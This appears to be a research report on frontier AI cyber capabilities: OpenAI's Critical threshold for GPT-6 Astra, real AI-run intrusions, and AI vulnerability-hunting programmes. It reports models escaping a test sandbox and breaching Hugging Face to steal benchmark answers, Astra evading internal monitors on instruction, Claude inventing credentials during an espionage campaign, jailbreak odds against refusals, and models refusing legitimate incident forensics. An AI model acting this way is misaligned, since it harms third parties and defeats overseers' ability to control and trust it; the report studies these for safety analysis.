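- The zero-day condition: the model can find zero-days and build working exploits of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". A zero-day is a software flaw that the maker doesn't know about, so no patch exists. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw.
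- The novel-attack condition: given only a general goal, the model can plan a new strategy for a cyberattack on a hardened target and carry it out from start to finish.

Several of these words are vague, and the answer depends on how one reads them. OpenAI gives no number for "many", so one reader might accept two products while another might require twenty. "Critical systems" could mean power grids and hospitals, or the everyday software they run on. A "novel" strategy could be a new combination of familiar techniques, which is a modest requirement. It could also be a technique nobody has used before, a standard that nearly all human intruders would fail too.

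"Hardened" is the most difficult word to define. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) finds "limited consensus" on security best practice, even among the large AI developers that belong to the Forum. OpenAI's High level covers "reasonably hardened" targets, so Critical presumably requires tougher ones, but OpenAI doesn't specify the boundary between them.

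"Without human intervention" can't be literal, because a person always sets the goal and supplies the computers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) paraphrases it as "without a person guiding each step", which is a weaker standard, because an agent that needed one expert hint a day would meet it but fail the formal definition. The same summary closely follows the zero-day condition, which suggests that OpenAI based the rating mainly on that condition, although it doesn't specify which condition Astra met.

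### From warning to release

On the night of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, and it announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began to monitor every use of the model as an agent. Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that development would slow until the right safeguards were in place, as the framework required.

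OpenAI disclosed a wider slowdown on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned training run was still on hold. Monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered. If staff could not establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false, they were expected to pause the activity.

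The threshold was only part of the reason for the slowdown. OpenAI's models had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during a test, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the two-week pause came in the aftermath of that incident. But Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company told reporters its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Because the two causes came so close together, outsiders can't tell how much the threshold alone would have slowed OpenAI down.

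OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August, formally rated Astra as Critical on 1 September and released it two days later, on 3 September. The 7 August warning had more effect than the formal rating, because OpenAI tightened its safeguards as soon as it could not rule out a Critical rating. This is a sensible way to use a vague threshold, since OpenAI could act without first settling how many systems count as "many".

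OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra despite its Critical rating. An internal safety group reviewed the safeguards and made a recommendation, and OpenAI's leaders then decided that the safeguards were sufficient. The LessWrong review, however, had treated Critical as a level at which a developer should stop training the model and ideally go back to an earlier version.

### Who can use Astra's cyber abilities

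OpenAI released Astra to the public but restricted its advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. It planned to give vetted defenders access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI measured how often Astra created proof-of-concept exploits, which show that a flaw is real so that someone can fix it. Astra completed 2.4% of these tasks with its ordinary safeguards and 92% under Daybreak Blue. On exercises in which security staff imitate attackers, its completion rate rose from 7.4% to 76.9%.

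Access matters to the strategic balance because a vetted company and a member of the public can get very different help from the same model. That difference lasts only as long as the safeguards hold. In tests with prompts written to get around its training, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each prompt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried eight prompts would have roughly even odds of getting past the refusals at least once.

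OpenAI adds filters, account checks and monitoring for this reason. Four private firms that tried to defeat the whole set of safeguards found no method that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious failure. OpenAI's own searches found new ways to get help with exploits, and it then added protections against them. OpenAI also found that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when researchers told it to, which makes monitoring a less dependable last line of defence than it was for earlier models.

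### OpenAI's evidence

The most prominent result was Astra's 100% score on ExploitBench, which it achieved even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tested. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working exploits. It contains 41 flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model receives the source code, a short description and the fix. It earns partial credit for intermediate steps and full credit for running code of its own choosing.

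This is weaker evidence than it looks. ExploitBench gives credit for the best of five attempts, so a model can score 100% without being reliable. Suppose an agent had an independent 50% chance of success on every attempt:

$$1 - 0.5^5 \approx 0.97 \qquad\qquad 0.97^{41} \approx 0.27$$

It would succeed at least once on about 97% of the flaws and get a perfect score about 27% of the time. The benchmark also tests V8 alone, without all the defences of a complete browser.

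Some of the flaws may also have been in Astra's training data, a problem known as contamination. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different one from 2024 and exploited that instead. OpenAI therefore assembled a new set of 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ends. On this set, Astra again ran code of its own choosing far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, while using far less text.

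The new set deals with most of the contamination problem, but it covers the same engine, so it can't show that Astra succeeds against many kinds of software. Astra also found two zero-days that were not part of the test and used them in its exploits. This is much better evidence of original work than the perfect score, because a model can't have memorised a flaw that nobody had reported.

Another internal test covered more kinds of software, using 22 components similar to ones in OpenAI's own systems. All but one of the flaws involved were zero-days. Astra broke 10 of the components, and GPT-5.6 Sol broke one. OpenAI surrounds such components with further layers of protection in its own systems, so the test targets were not fully hardened.

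Tests on two widely used products, a browser and the core of an operating system, most closely matched the zero-day condition. Astra had the source code, standard research tools, web access and up to 64 copies of itself to divide the work. OpenAI's experts supervised the runs for safety and checked the results, but were not allowed to suggest ideas or steer the research.

Astra took over the browser after 29 hours, but the experts then found that this build lacked some of the protections in the official release. They asked Astra to adapt its exploit to that release, which took another 12 hours. On the operating system, Astra went from an ordinary user's permissions to full control within 12 hours.

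These results nearly meet the "without human intervention" condition, except that people noticed the first browser was too easy and sent Astra back to work. That help was small, because a real attacker would probably have discovered the problem when the exploit failed on an ordinary machine. "Hardened" also seems a fair description of a major browser's official release with its normal protections on.

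The tests are less convincing evidence that Astra meets the "many" requirement. OpenAI describes successes against two hardened products and gives no success rate over repeated runs. It also withholds the products' names and configurations to protect people who may not yet have patches. That is responsible, but it prevents outsiders from judging how well the makers had secured them. Browsers and operating systems are critical in the sense that almost everything else depends on them, but neither test shows that Astra could take over a power station.

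### Irregular's evaluation

Irregular's tests covered a much wider range of targets. Its FrontierCyber benchmark has 226 challenges that use current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
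| All challenges | 15% | 38% |

Both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, so Irregular's predictions of difficulty are only a rough guide. The Elite challenges do seem harder for Astra, which solved none of the seven. If it could solve them as often as Hard ones, it would have only a 3% chance of failing them all. But with so few challenges, a true success rate as high as 35% would still be reasonably compatible with that result.

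Astra's successes included zero-days in browsers, mobile phones and databases. One would have let a stranger read and change any data in a widely used cloud database. On ten longer scenarios that required a complete attack, its average success rate was 59%, up from 27%. Irregular also estimated that each success cost about a third as much as with GPT-5.6 Sol, assuming the same price per token. Performance on evasion, however, barely changed.

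These results strengthen the case for "many", because they cover several unrelated kinds of product. They seem to weaken the case for "hardened", because Irregular saw no success against "fully hardened" targets.

As with Zero Energy, a stricter meaning of "hardened" could explain the difference, and OpenAI's definition of Critical does not include the word "fully". The conditions also differed. Irregular's agents had no internet access, while OpenAI's could search the web and split the work among dozens of copies.

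Browsers are the only kind of product on which the two tests can be compared directly, and OpenAI's target was harder. Irregular switched off the browser's sandbox, which keeps a compromised web page away from the rest of the computer. The exploit from Irregular's test would have needed a second flaw to take over an ordinary browser. In OpenAI's test, Astra got past the sandbox as well.

Together, the tests are good evidence that GPT-6 Astra meets the zero-day condition and weaker evidence that it meets the novel-attack condition. AISI's later results from Zero Energy are better evidence on novel attacks, because the agents took control of a whole network with no planted route. OpenAI did not have those results when it decided on the rating.

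### Can developers grade themselves?

OpenAI wrote the definition of Critical, chose most of the tests, interpreted the results and decided that its safeguards were good enough to release the model. It would also lose money from a long delay. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, criticizes the framework for not saying how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". A company could fully comply with such a framework and still release a dangerous model.

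Outside testing answers part of this objection. Irregular confirmed a large increase in ability with its own challenges, and AISI later did the same on a range that OpenAI had not built. OpenAI could also have pointed to the seven unsolved Elite challenges and argued for the lower rating of High. A company that wanted only to avoid restrictions would have done so, although a reputation for having the most powerful model also has commercial value.

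But these outside tests mostly checked what Astra could do. The decision to release it depended just as much on whether the safeguards would hold, and the incentive to judge generously is stronger there. OpenAI invited the firms that tested the safeguards, and they used its scoring rules. Irregular also worked with OpenAI and could test the model before release only because OpenAI gave it access.

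OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls on governments to strengthen public institutions so that they can test models before release and support independent assessments. Such an institution would help most if it could also judge the safeguards and publish its findings before release, whereas AISI's report on Zero Energy appeared 89 days after Astra went on sale.

### Other developers' thresholds

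Most large developers base their cyber thresholds on two capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum describes these as enabling people with little expertise to carry out sophisticated attacks, and carrying out a complete attack without human help. The exact wording varies considerably among developers.

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* bases its thresholds on the harm an attack would cause. The wording for Anthropic and Google DeepMind below comes from the Forum's comparison, which was accurate in January 2026.

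| Developer | What a model must be able to do | Standard for the target |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Critical) | Find and exploit zero-days, or carry out novel attacks, without human help | "Hardened" |
| Anthropic (2025 policy) | Significantly improve or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks | None given |
| Google DeepMind | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | None given |
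| Meta (intrusions) | Make attacks that cause mass casualties or major financial loss much cheaper or faster | Security typical of that kind of organisation |
| Meta (zero-days) | Cause harm on the same scale by automatically exploiting flaws that take expert teams a month or more to find | Current popular software |

The Anthropic entry is out of date. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's original policy promised a pause if adequate safeguards were not ready in time, but the company substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July centres on a safety roadmap and regular risk reports with external review. The older wording still indicates which abilities worry Anthropic, but it may no longer determine when the company acts.

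Meta has also changed the wording of its threshold for intrusions, which used to involve an organisation that followed best practice and had every patch installed. The current wording refers to typical security, so a less capable model could meet that part of the test. Meta's third cyber outcome is large-scale fraud, which has little to do with hacking skill.

Meta's standard, a month of expert work, is the easiest in the table to measure, and it resembles a time horizon. A month is far longer than any task in AISI's short-task suite. Outsiders also can't use the standard to determine how Meta would have rated Astra, because OpenAI has not estimated how long a human team would have needed to break into the same browser. DeepMind's threshold is even harder for them to apply because it requires an estimate of harm, which depends on who gets the model as well as what it can do.

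Developers have not agreed on how to turn such evidence into a decision. The Forum recommends combining several kinds of test, because no single result is likely to be conclusive, but it does not specify which combination would be enough. It also points out that the frameworks concentrate on unskilled attackers and generally ignore what highly skilled, well-funded groups could do with AI. This is a serious gap, because an intelligence service that used AI to double its successful intrusions might shift the strategic balance even if novices became no more dangerous.

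### Changes since the rating

In August, OpenAI promised to "evolve" the Preparedness Framework to cover training as well as release, but it does not appear to have published a third version. Constantin (2026) described the planned change as a rewrite in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. In May, the company had published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. That document did not replace the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) called "the foundation" of its approach.

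Since then, OpenAI has changed its practices more than its definitions. Its September paper, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, proposes that developers make a structured, evidence-based argument about risk before continuing any large reinforcement learning run. OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify the idea. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November, covers safeguards at each stage from research to public release. Neither paper changes the two conditions for Critical, so "many" and "hardened" are still as vague as they were in August.

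### No thresholds for drugs or intelligence

No leading developer appears to have an equivalent of the Critical cyber rating for drug discovery or intelligence analysis. OpenAI tracks biological and chemical abilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Meta's framework covers chemical and biological risks, cybersecurity and loss of control over AI.

The biology thresholds concern weapons, not drug discovery. At OpenAI, the High level involves a novice working with a known pathogen, and Critical involves an expert working with a new one. A model could greatly help a drug company without reaching either level, or reach one without being able to find a useful medicine.

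Some of the underlying skills overlap. One of OpenAI's tests uses unpublished data from Velocity Bio, which develops laboratory measurements for drug discovery. The model has to predict how small changes to a human protein affect its function. Astra scored 0.40 on a scale where 1 is a perfect prediction, up from 0.30 for GPT-5.6 Sol but below OpenAI's provisional warning level of 0.60. That level reflects experts' judgement about danger, so it doesn't show how good a model must be to speed up drug discovery.

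Intelligence analysis falls outside these frameworks, which are meant to prevent catastrophic harm. Better analysis can shift the strategic balance without causing such harm, so a model could transform an intelligence agency's work without triggering any of the frameworks' commitments.

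## AI agents in real intrusions

AI agents have broken into real organisations in at least two well-documented incidents. In 2025, hackers used Anthropic's Claude to attack about 30 companies and government agencies. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test that went wrong. These incidents are good evidence that agents can do this outside a simulation, but the evidence on how often it happens and how much skill it takes is much weaker.

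### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in mid-September of that year. The operators ran Claude as an agent against roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful break-ins, which would be about one target in six if a handful means about five.

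In its shorter announcement, Anthropic blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group "with high confidence", but it published no evidence for the attribution. Its September 2026 threat report uses the weaker phrase "suspected state-sponsored".

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. It based this on the pace and volume of requests but did not define a unit of work, so the figure is best read as "most of the labour". People chose all the targets and approved the main steps, which took perhaps four to six decisions per campaign. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes, so the person contributed about 3–4% of the working time.

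Claude often overstated its findings and occasionally invented data. It claimed to have login credentials that did not work, and it presented public information as an important discovery. The operators therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Operators can catch a false password as soon as they try it, but judging whether a stolen document is valuable takes much longer.

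Security researchers objected that outsiders could check very little of this account. The 13-page report names no victims and contains no indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as network addresses, that other organisations can use to search their own records for the same intruder. Anthropic also corrected its announcement the day after publication. The original said the AI made thousands of requests per second, which overstated the peak speed at least a hundredfold. The AI had made thousands of requests in total, often several per second.

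Anthropic has since answered the criticism in part by publishing indicators of compromise for several newer cases in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) adds that the 2025 campaign had compromised critical infrastructure, but it was written for Anthropic, so it is not independent confirmation. The campaign itself is credible because a company has an obvious reason not to invent misuse of its own product, although the story also advertises how capable the product is. The 80–90% figure is much less certain.

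### The Hugging Face incident

The evidence is better for the second case, because the victim and the developer of the attacking models both investigated it. According to OpenAI (2026), the company was testing a combination of models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill. OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals and left off the filters it uses in public products. The models got out of the isolated test environment, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the benchmark's answers, and broke in to get them.

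*Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) dates the attack to 9–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July without knowing whose models were responsible, and OpenAI came forward on 21 July.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no tampering with its public models and datasets, and it verified that its published software was clean. OpenAI established that its models had taken test solutions from Hugging Face's production database, using zero-days and stolen credentials. The models had no access to the source code of the systems they attacked. They also got into four accounts on four other services.

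The Decoder reported that the agents took about 17,600 actions over two and a half days, or roughly five a minute. Most of the actions failed, but an intruder who can retry freely needs only one route that works, so the compounding formula does not apply here. Even if only one action in a hundred had made progress, 176 actions would have done so.

Failed actions can give an intruder away, though. Hugging Face detected the break-in with a system that uses a language model to separate real warnings from noise. The company then had AI agents reconstruct the attack from its logs, which took hours instead of the usual days. It first tried Anthropic's models, but they refused much of the work because the logs were full of real attack commands. These safeguards slowed the investigation, and Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The attacking models,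 by contrast, were running with reduced safeguards.

Neither company reacted especially quickly. The intruder moved through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach someone within minutes on any day. OpenAI took at least a week to realise that its models were responsible. OpenAI says its own security team discovered the activity, but Forlini, citing Reuters, writes that staff began to see the signs only on 18–19 July, after Hugging Face had disclosed the intrusion. Constantin reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped, because it had underestimated what the model could do.

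| | Espionage campaign, 2025 | Hugging Face, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the target | Human operators | The models |
| Human role during the attack | Approval of the main steps | None |
| Known result | A handful of break-ins among about 30 targets | One company breached, plus four accounts elsewhere |
| Who has confirmed it publicly | Anthropic | OpenAI and Hugging Face |

OpenAI concluded that the abilities seen in AISI's simulated networks "do apply in real-world settings". That is clearly right for at least one organisation, Hugging Face, which, unlike Zero Energy, had real users and a working security team. The models also chose Hugging Face for what it held, not because it looked like an easy target.

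One break-in is not enough to estimate a success rate. Hugging Face considers AI platforms unusually exposed in some respects, so a bank might be harder to break into. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to solve Zero Energy, which suggests either that Hugging Face was easier or that the prototype did the difficult parts. OpenAI did not specify in its account which model did which part of the work. The incident is also poor evidence about sabotage. According to Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical report, the agent ran every destructive cloud command in a mode that only simulates the effect.

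Even so, after Hugging Face and Zero Energy, expert opinion from earlier in the year is no longer a safe description of the best models. TechInformed quotes the *International AI Safety Report 2026* as finding that fully autonomous attacks "remain limited" because AI could not reliably carry out long, multi-stage sequences.

### How much skill an attacker needs

Neither incident involved beginners. RAND has come closest to testing what beginners can do with agents, in two studies that use the same challenges. Participants in the first study had chatbots rather than agents, and the second used agents but recruited no beginners.

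*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the first study, a randomised trial that AISI commissioned. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted three complete attack exercises. Half could use models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and the other half worked without AI.

On the easiest exercise, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for technical participants. Hardly anyone finished the harder exercises, with or without AI. Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants did so 1.4 times faster. Most of the uplift estimates were not statistically significant.

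That does not mean the uplift was zero. If half the participants were novices, about 39 of them had AI and 39 did not. The margin of error on the difference between the two completion rates could then be as large as

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{39} + \frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{39}} \approx 0.22$$

or 22 points. A trial of this size could easily fail to confirm a real gain of 18 points. Safeguards probably reduced the gain as well. Half of the people with AI met at least one refusal, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-up requests.

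In the second study, Sperisen and colleagues gave the challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, using Sonnet and Opus 4.6. It solved each one in less than an hour, for under $20 in total. The human participants had been given eight hours. The researchers put no meaningful security knowledge in their prompts and stepped in only when a process hung.

RAND concludes that anyone able to install Claude Code could now do the same. This is plausible for these challenges, but it is an inference, because researchers ran the agent and a novice might not recognise a hung process or a false report of success. One model also used progress that another model had left on the target, so some of the reported times and costs may be too low. RAND changed both the models and the way of using them, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of newer models from the effect of letting them act.

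The targets were passive and had known ways in. A real attacker also has to choose a victim, stay unnoticed and turn access into money or intelligence. Other evidence on skill is mixed. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) covers a hacking contest with 1,078 teams, 120 of which used agents. Experienced teams gained a lot from agents, while less-skilled teams did worse. This is weaker evidence than a randomised trial would provide, because the teams that used agents may have differed from the rest in other ways.

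Guru and colleagues, by contrast, found that skill mattered little among people whom Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking. An account holder's technical skill had a correlation of 0.28 with the other parts of a risk score and explained about 8% of the variation. Both findings could hold if agents replace technical skill in routine break-ins but skilled users still get more out of them on hard problems.

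### Counting AI-run attacks

Guru and colleagues scored the risk of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026, combining the user's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. The share at medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. These figures are a partial substitute for the ideal statistic, an annual count of AI-run attacks under a fixed definition.

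This is a count of worrying users, not of successful attacks. The researchers also included only accounts with enough detail to classify, and they acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase. A rough calculation shows how much it would have to explain. The odds that an account in the sample was medium risk or higher rose by a factor of

$$\frac{0.561/0.439}{0.335/0.665} \approx 2.5$$

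If nothing had changed among the attackers, Anthropic would have had to become about two and a half times better at finding and documenting riskier accounts, relative to the others. That could happen in a year when the company was working hard on this problem, but it would be a large change, so some of the increase is probably real.

Most of these people used Claude to prepare attacks. About 69% sought help building malware and other tools, while only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used it to move from machine to machine inside a network. Agents that ran an intrusion from start to finish were still unusual in this sample.

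Google describes the trend in attackers' use of AI mainly in words. In February, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported "productivity gains" in attackers' existing work, and by May the group was writing of "industrial-scale application". The stronger wording doesn't measure how much the attacks increased. In a more concrete finding, Google reported in *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* that it had for the first time caught an attacker with a zero-day exploit it believes was developed with AI. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, and Google thinks its discovery may have prevented that.

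In its report on the year to June 2026, Microsoft (2026) argues that AI has compressed "the security cycle from days to minutes". Coker (2026) reports that the company believes attackers have gained the advantage over defenders, and Geller (2026) notes that the changes include automated ransomware attacks.

Microsoft sees a very large number of attacks, so its judgement deserves weight, but it also sells security products. Speed is an ambiguous measure. Average attack times could fall because AI does the work faster, or because criminals have moved to simpler attacks that were always quick.

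### Old work done faster, and attacks once out of reach

Most of the public cases are familiar attacks that now take less human effort. In its September report, Anthropic found that none of the operations it described depended on an entirely novel technique. Attackers still relied on stolen passwords, unpatched machines and deceptive emails, but they handed the labour to agents, which could work on many victims at once. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* gives two examples from criminals linked to the ShinyHunters group. In one, the attackers took more than 2,100 access tokens from over 40 corporate customers in about 34 hours. In the other, they went from a single stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

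Cheaper labour alone can make new victims worth attacking. A criminal who cares only about money will attack when the chance of success $p$ times the payoff $V$ exceeds the cost $C$, so the payoff must exceed $C/p$. If an attack costs $10,000 and works 5% of the time, the payoff must exceed $200,000. If agents cut the cost to $1,000 with the same technique and success rate, the minimum falls to $20,000, and many small firms become worth attacking for the first time.

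Agents can also let a person carry out a familiar kind of attack that they could not have managed alone. Anthropic describes one French-speaking hacktivist who targeted 42 organisations, mostly connected with European politics, and broke into at least 14. A team of experienced hackers could have done this years ago, but it would have been very difficult for one person.

There are fewer possible examples of attacks that even strong teams would have struggled to carry out without agents. CyberScoop reports that a group including two Chinese undergraduates used agents to find more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. Such candidate flaws often turn out to be useless, and the students were not novices, since one had interned at a security company. Skilled people could already find zero-days, so the change would be in how many they find, which also depends on how fast defenders find and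 fix the same flaws.

The Hugging Face incident is another possible example of superhuman skill, because agents planned and carried out a long attack that combined several previously unknown flaws. But nobody has estimated how long a good human team would have needed, so the incident is clearer evidence that the agents acted independently of human direction than that their skill was superhuman.

Cheaper routine attacks mainly hurt organisations with weak security and narrow the gap between criminals and states. An intelligence service that already has hundreds of skilled hackers gains less from automating their work, unless a shortage of labour was limiting how many targets it could pursue.

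### Attacks the public never sees

An AI-run attack becomes public only if someone detects it, recognises that an AI ran it and decides to disclose it. Suppose there are 1,000 such attacks in a year. If victims detect half, investigators recognise the AI in 10% of those, and half of the recognised cases become public, there will be 25 reported attacks. If investigators recognise the AI in 30% of detected cases the following year, reported attacks will rise to 75 even if the number of attacks stays the same.

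The missing cases differ systematically from the reported ones. Clumsy attacks are easier to notice than stealthy ones, so the record may make agents look noisier and less competent than they are. Attempts that fail at the first step also tend to go unreported, which makes agents look more successful. Anthropic warns that it chose its September cases because they were the most notable and novel, so its finding that AI directly executed or orchestrated most of the operations cannot be applied to cybercrime in general.

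An AI agent is hard for a victim to recognize because the victim sees only the traffic on its network, and a fast human team with good scripts can look much the same. The model's developer can see the instructions given to the model only if the attacker uses that developer's service. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out that sophisticated attackers may choose open-weight models or other providers to avoid being watched, so Anthropic's data probably understate what the most capable attackers are doing.

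Disclosure also depends on incentives. A developer that reports misuse can show that it is vigilant and that its models are powerful, but risks regulation and embarrassment. Many victims prefer to say nothing, and an intelligence service that discovers a rival's AI agent in its network may stay quiet so it can keep watching the agent.

Aguirre and colleagues recommend a widely accessible database that links the misuse developers observe to the attacks victims suffer. Developers and victims each hold part of the evidence, so linking it would help investigators recognise more AI-run attacks. The database would still miss an attacker who runs an open-weight model on private machines, unless the attacker made a mistake that the victim could trace.

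## AI bug-hunting and the balance between attackers and defenders

Defenders use the same kinds of agents to search software for flaws before intruders find them. In 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI gave selected defenders access to hacking abilities that they withheld from the public. These programmes have found thousands of flaws, but the software's maintainers have fixed them much more slowly.

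AI has made software flaws easier to find. For now, this probably helps attackers against organisations that are slow to install fixes, and helps defenders who own their code and can update it quickly. In the long run, the balance between attackers and defenders depends at least as much on how fast people patch as on how good the models become.

### Project Glasswing's numbers

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. About 50 partners, mostly makers of widely used software, received access to Claude Mythos Preview to search their own products for bugs. Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and whose maintainers are often volunteers. Only the open-source work has a detailed public record.

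A "flaw found" can mean several things in that record. A model first flags a candidate. One of six outside security firms then tries to reproduce it and, if it is real, writes a report for the maintainers, who decide whether to fix it. Anthropic also sends some candidates to maintainers without this check. The November figures below come from Anthropic's dashboard (2026), and the May figures come from Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) and Coopersmith's mailing-list post *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026).

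| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates flagged by Claude | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed | 1,752 (serious ones only) | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 (serious ones only) | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reported without outside review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |

By November, reviewers had looked at only 17% of the candidates. After outside review, 1,862 reports had gone out, so most of the 6,009 confirmed flaws had not reached a maintainer that way. Some were duplicates of known bugs, but Anthropic says it is also holding back many others because it lacks the people to report them. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes human validation as the bottleneck.

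The reviewers confirmed 94.2% of the candidates they checked, but they gave priority to those that looked serious, so that rate is weak evidence about the 83% they did not check. The 94.2% also includes bugs that someone had already reported or that the maintainer does not intend to fix.

According to Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), Anthropic sent 45 vulnerability reports to Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl. Of the first 34 he examined, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were real but minor. Curl is unusually well studied, so the share of real vulnerabilities may be lower than average. But the reports took up the project's time, and KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) notes that curl now requires reports of low and medium severity to be made publicly because of the "avalanche" from all sources.

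Claude also overrates severity. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) compared ratings for flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had assessed. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Maintainers with long queues need severity ratings to decide what to fix first, and ratings that put about nine in ten flaws in the top categories don't help much with that decision.

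### Have the fixes stalled?

Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data. His later analysis for the company, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), calls the project's record "a staggering failure". He counted 217 fixes by 2 November, only 15 more than on 8 September, while the number of candidates grew by nearly 12,000.

The figure of 217 is accurate but misleading, because it is only the number of entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger of individual flaws. As KIberblick points out, the dashboard's 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to the report. Garrity himself recorded the dashboard's equivalent figure as 421 in September. By that measure, maintainers released 208 fixes in about two months, a slightly faster pace than over the summer.

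The backlog is still growing, though. Between 22 May and 2 November, maintainers received about 21 reports a day and patched about three. The number of reports without a known patch rose from 1,499 to 4,458. At three patches a day, maintainers would need about four years to clear them, even if Anthropic stopped sending reports. Some of those reports will turn out to be wrong and many were recent, so the true backlog is smaller, but it would have to be several times smaller to change the conclusion that maintainers are falling behind.

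In May, Anthropic said serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but only 75 of the 530 it had reported had been patched by then. If the average covers only finished patches, it leaves out the slow ones, and the true average could be much longer. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, security expert Bruce Schneier complained at the time that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking the public to trust figures it would not explain, which he called "a big problem". The dashboard has since partly resolved the complaint about secrecy.

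Garrity also argues that the flaws matter little, because attackers have exploited only two (about 0.45%) of the 442 that he traced to Anthropic in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities (known as CVEs). But attackers exploit very few flaws of any kind. Heaton (2026), in *The vulnerability that gets you is nine months old*, compared 248,176 public vulnerability records with the 1,656 flaws on the American government's list of those known to be exploited, a ratio of about 0.7%. At that rate, about three of the 442 would eventually be exploited, and most of them have been public for only a few months. The comparison is rough because VulnCheck uses its own list of exploited flaws, but two out of 442 does not suggest that Claude finds unusually harmless bugs.

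### Partners, Daybreak and DARPA's contest

Companies that search their own code do much better, because the people who find a flaw can also fix it and don't have to persuade a volunteer to read a report. Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by late May, and several told Anthropic that their rate of discovery had risen more than tenfold. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser. One release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual. Businesses using another Anthropic tool patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

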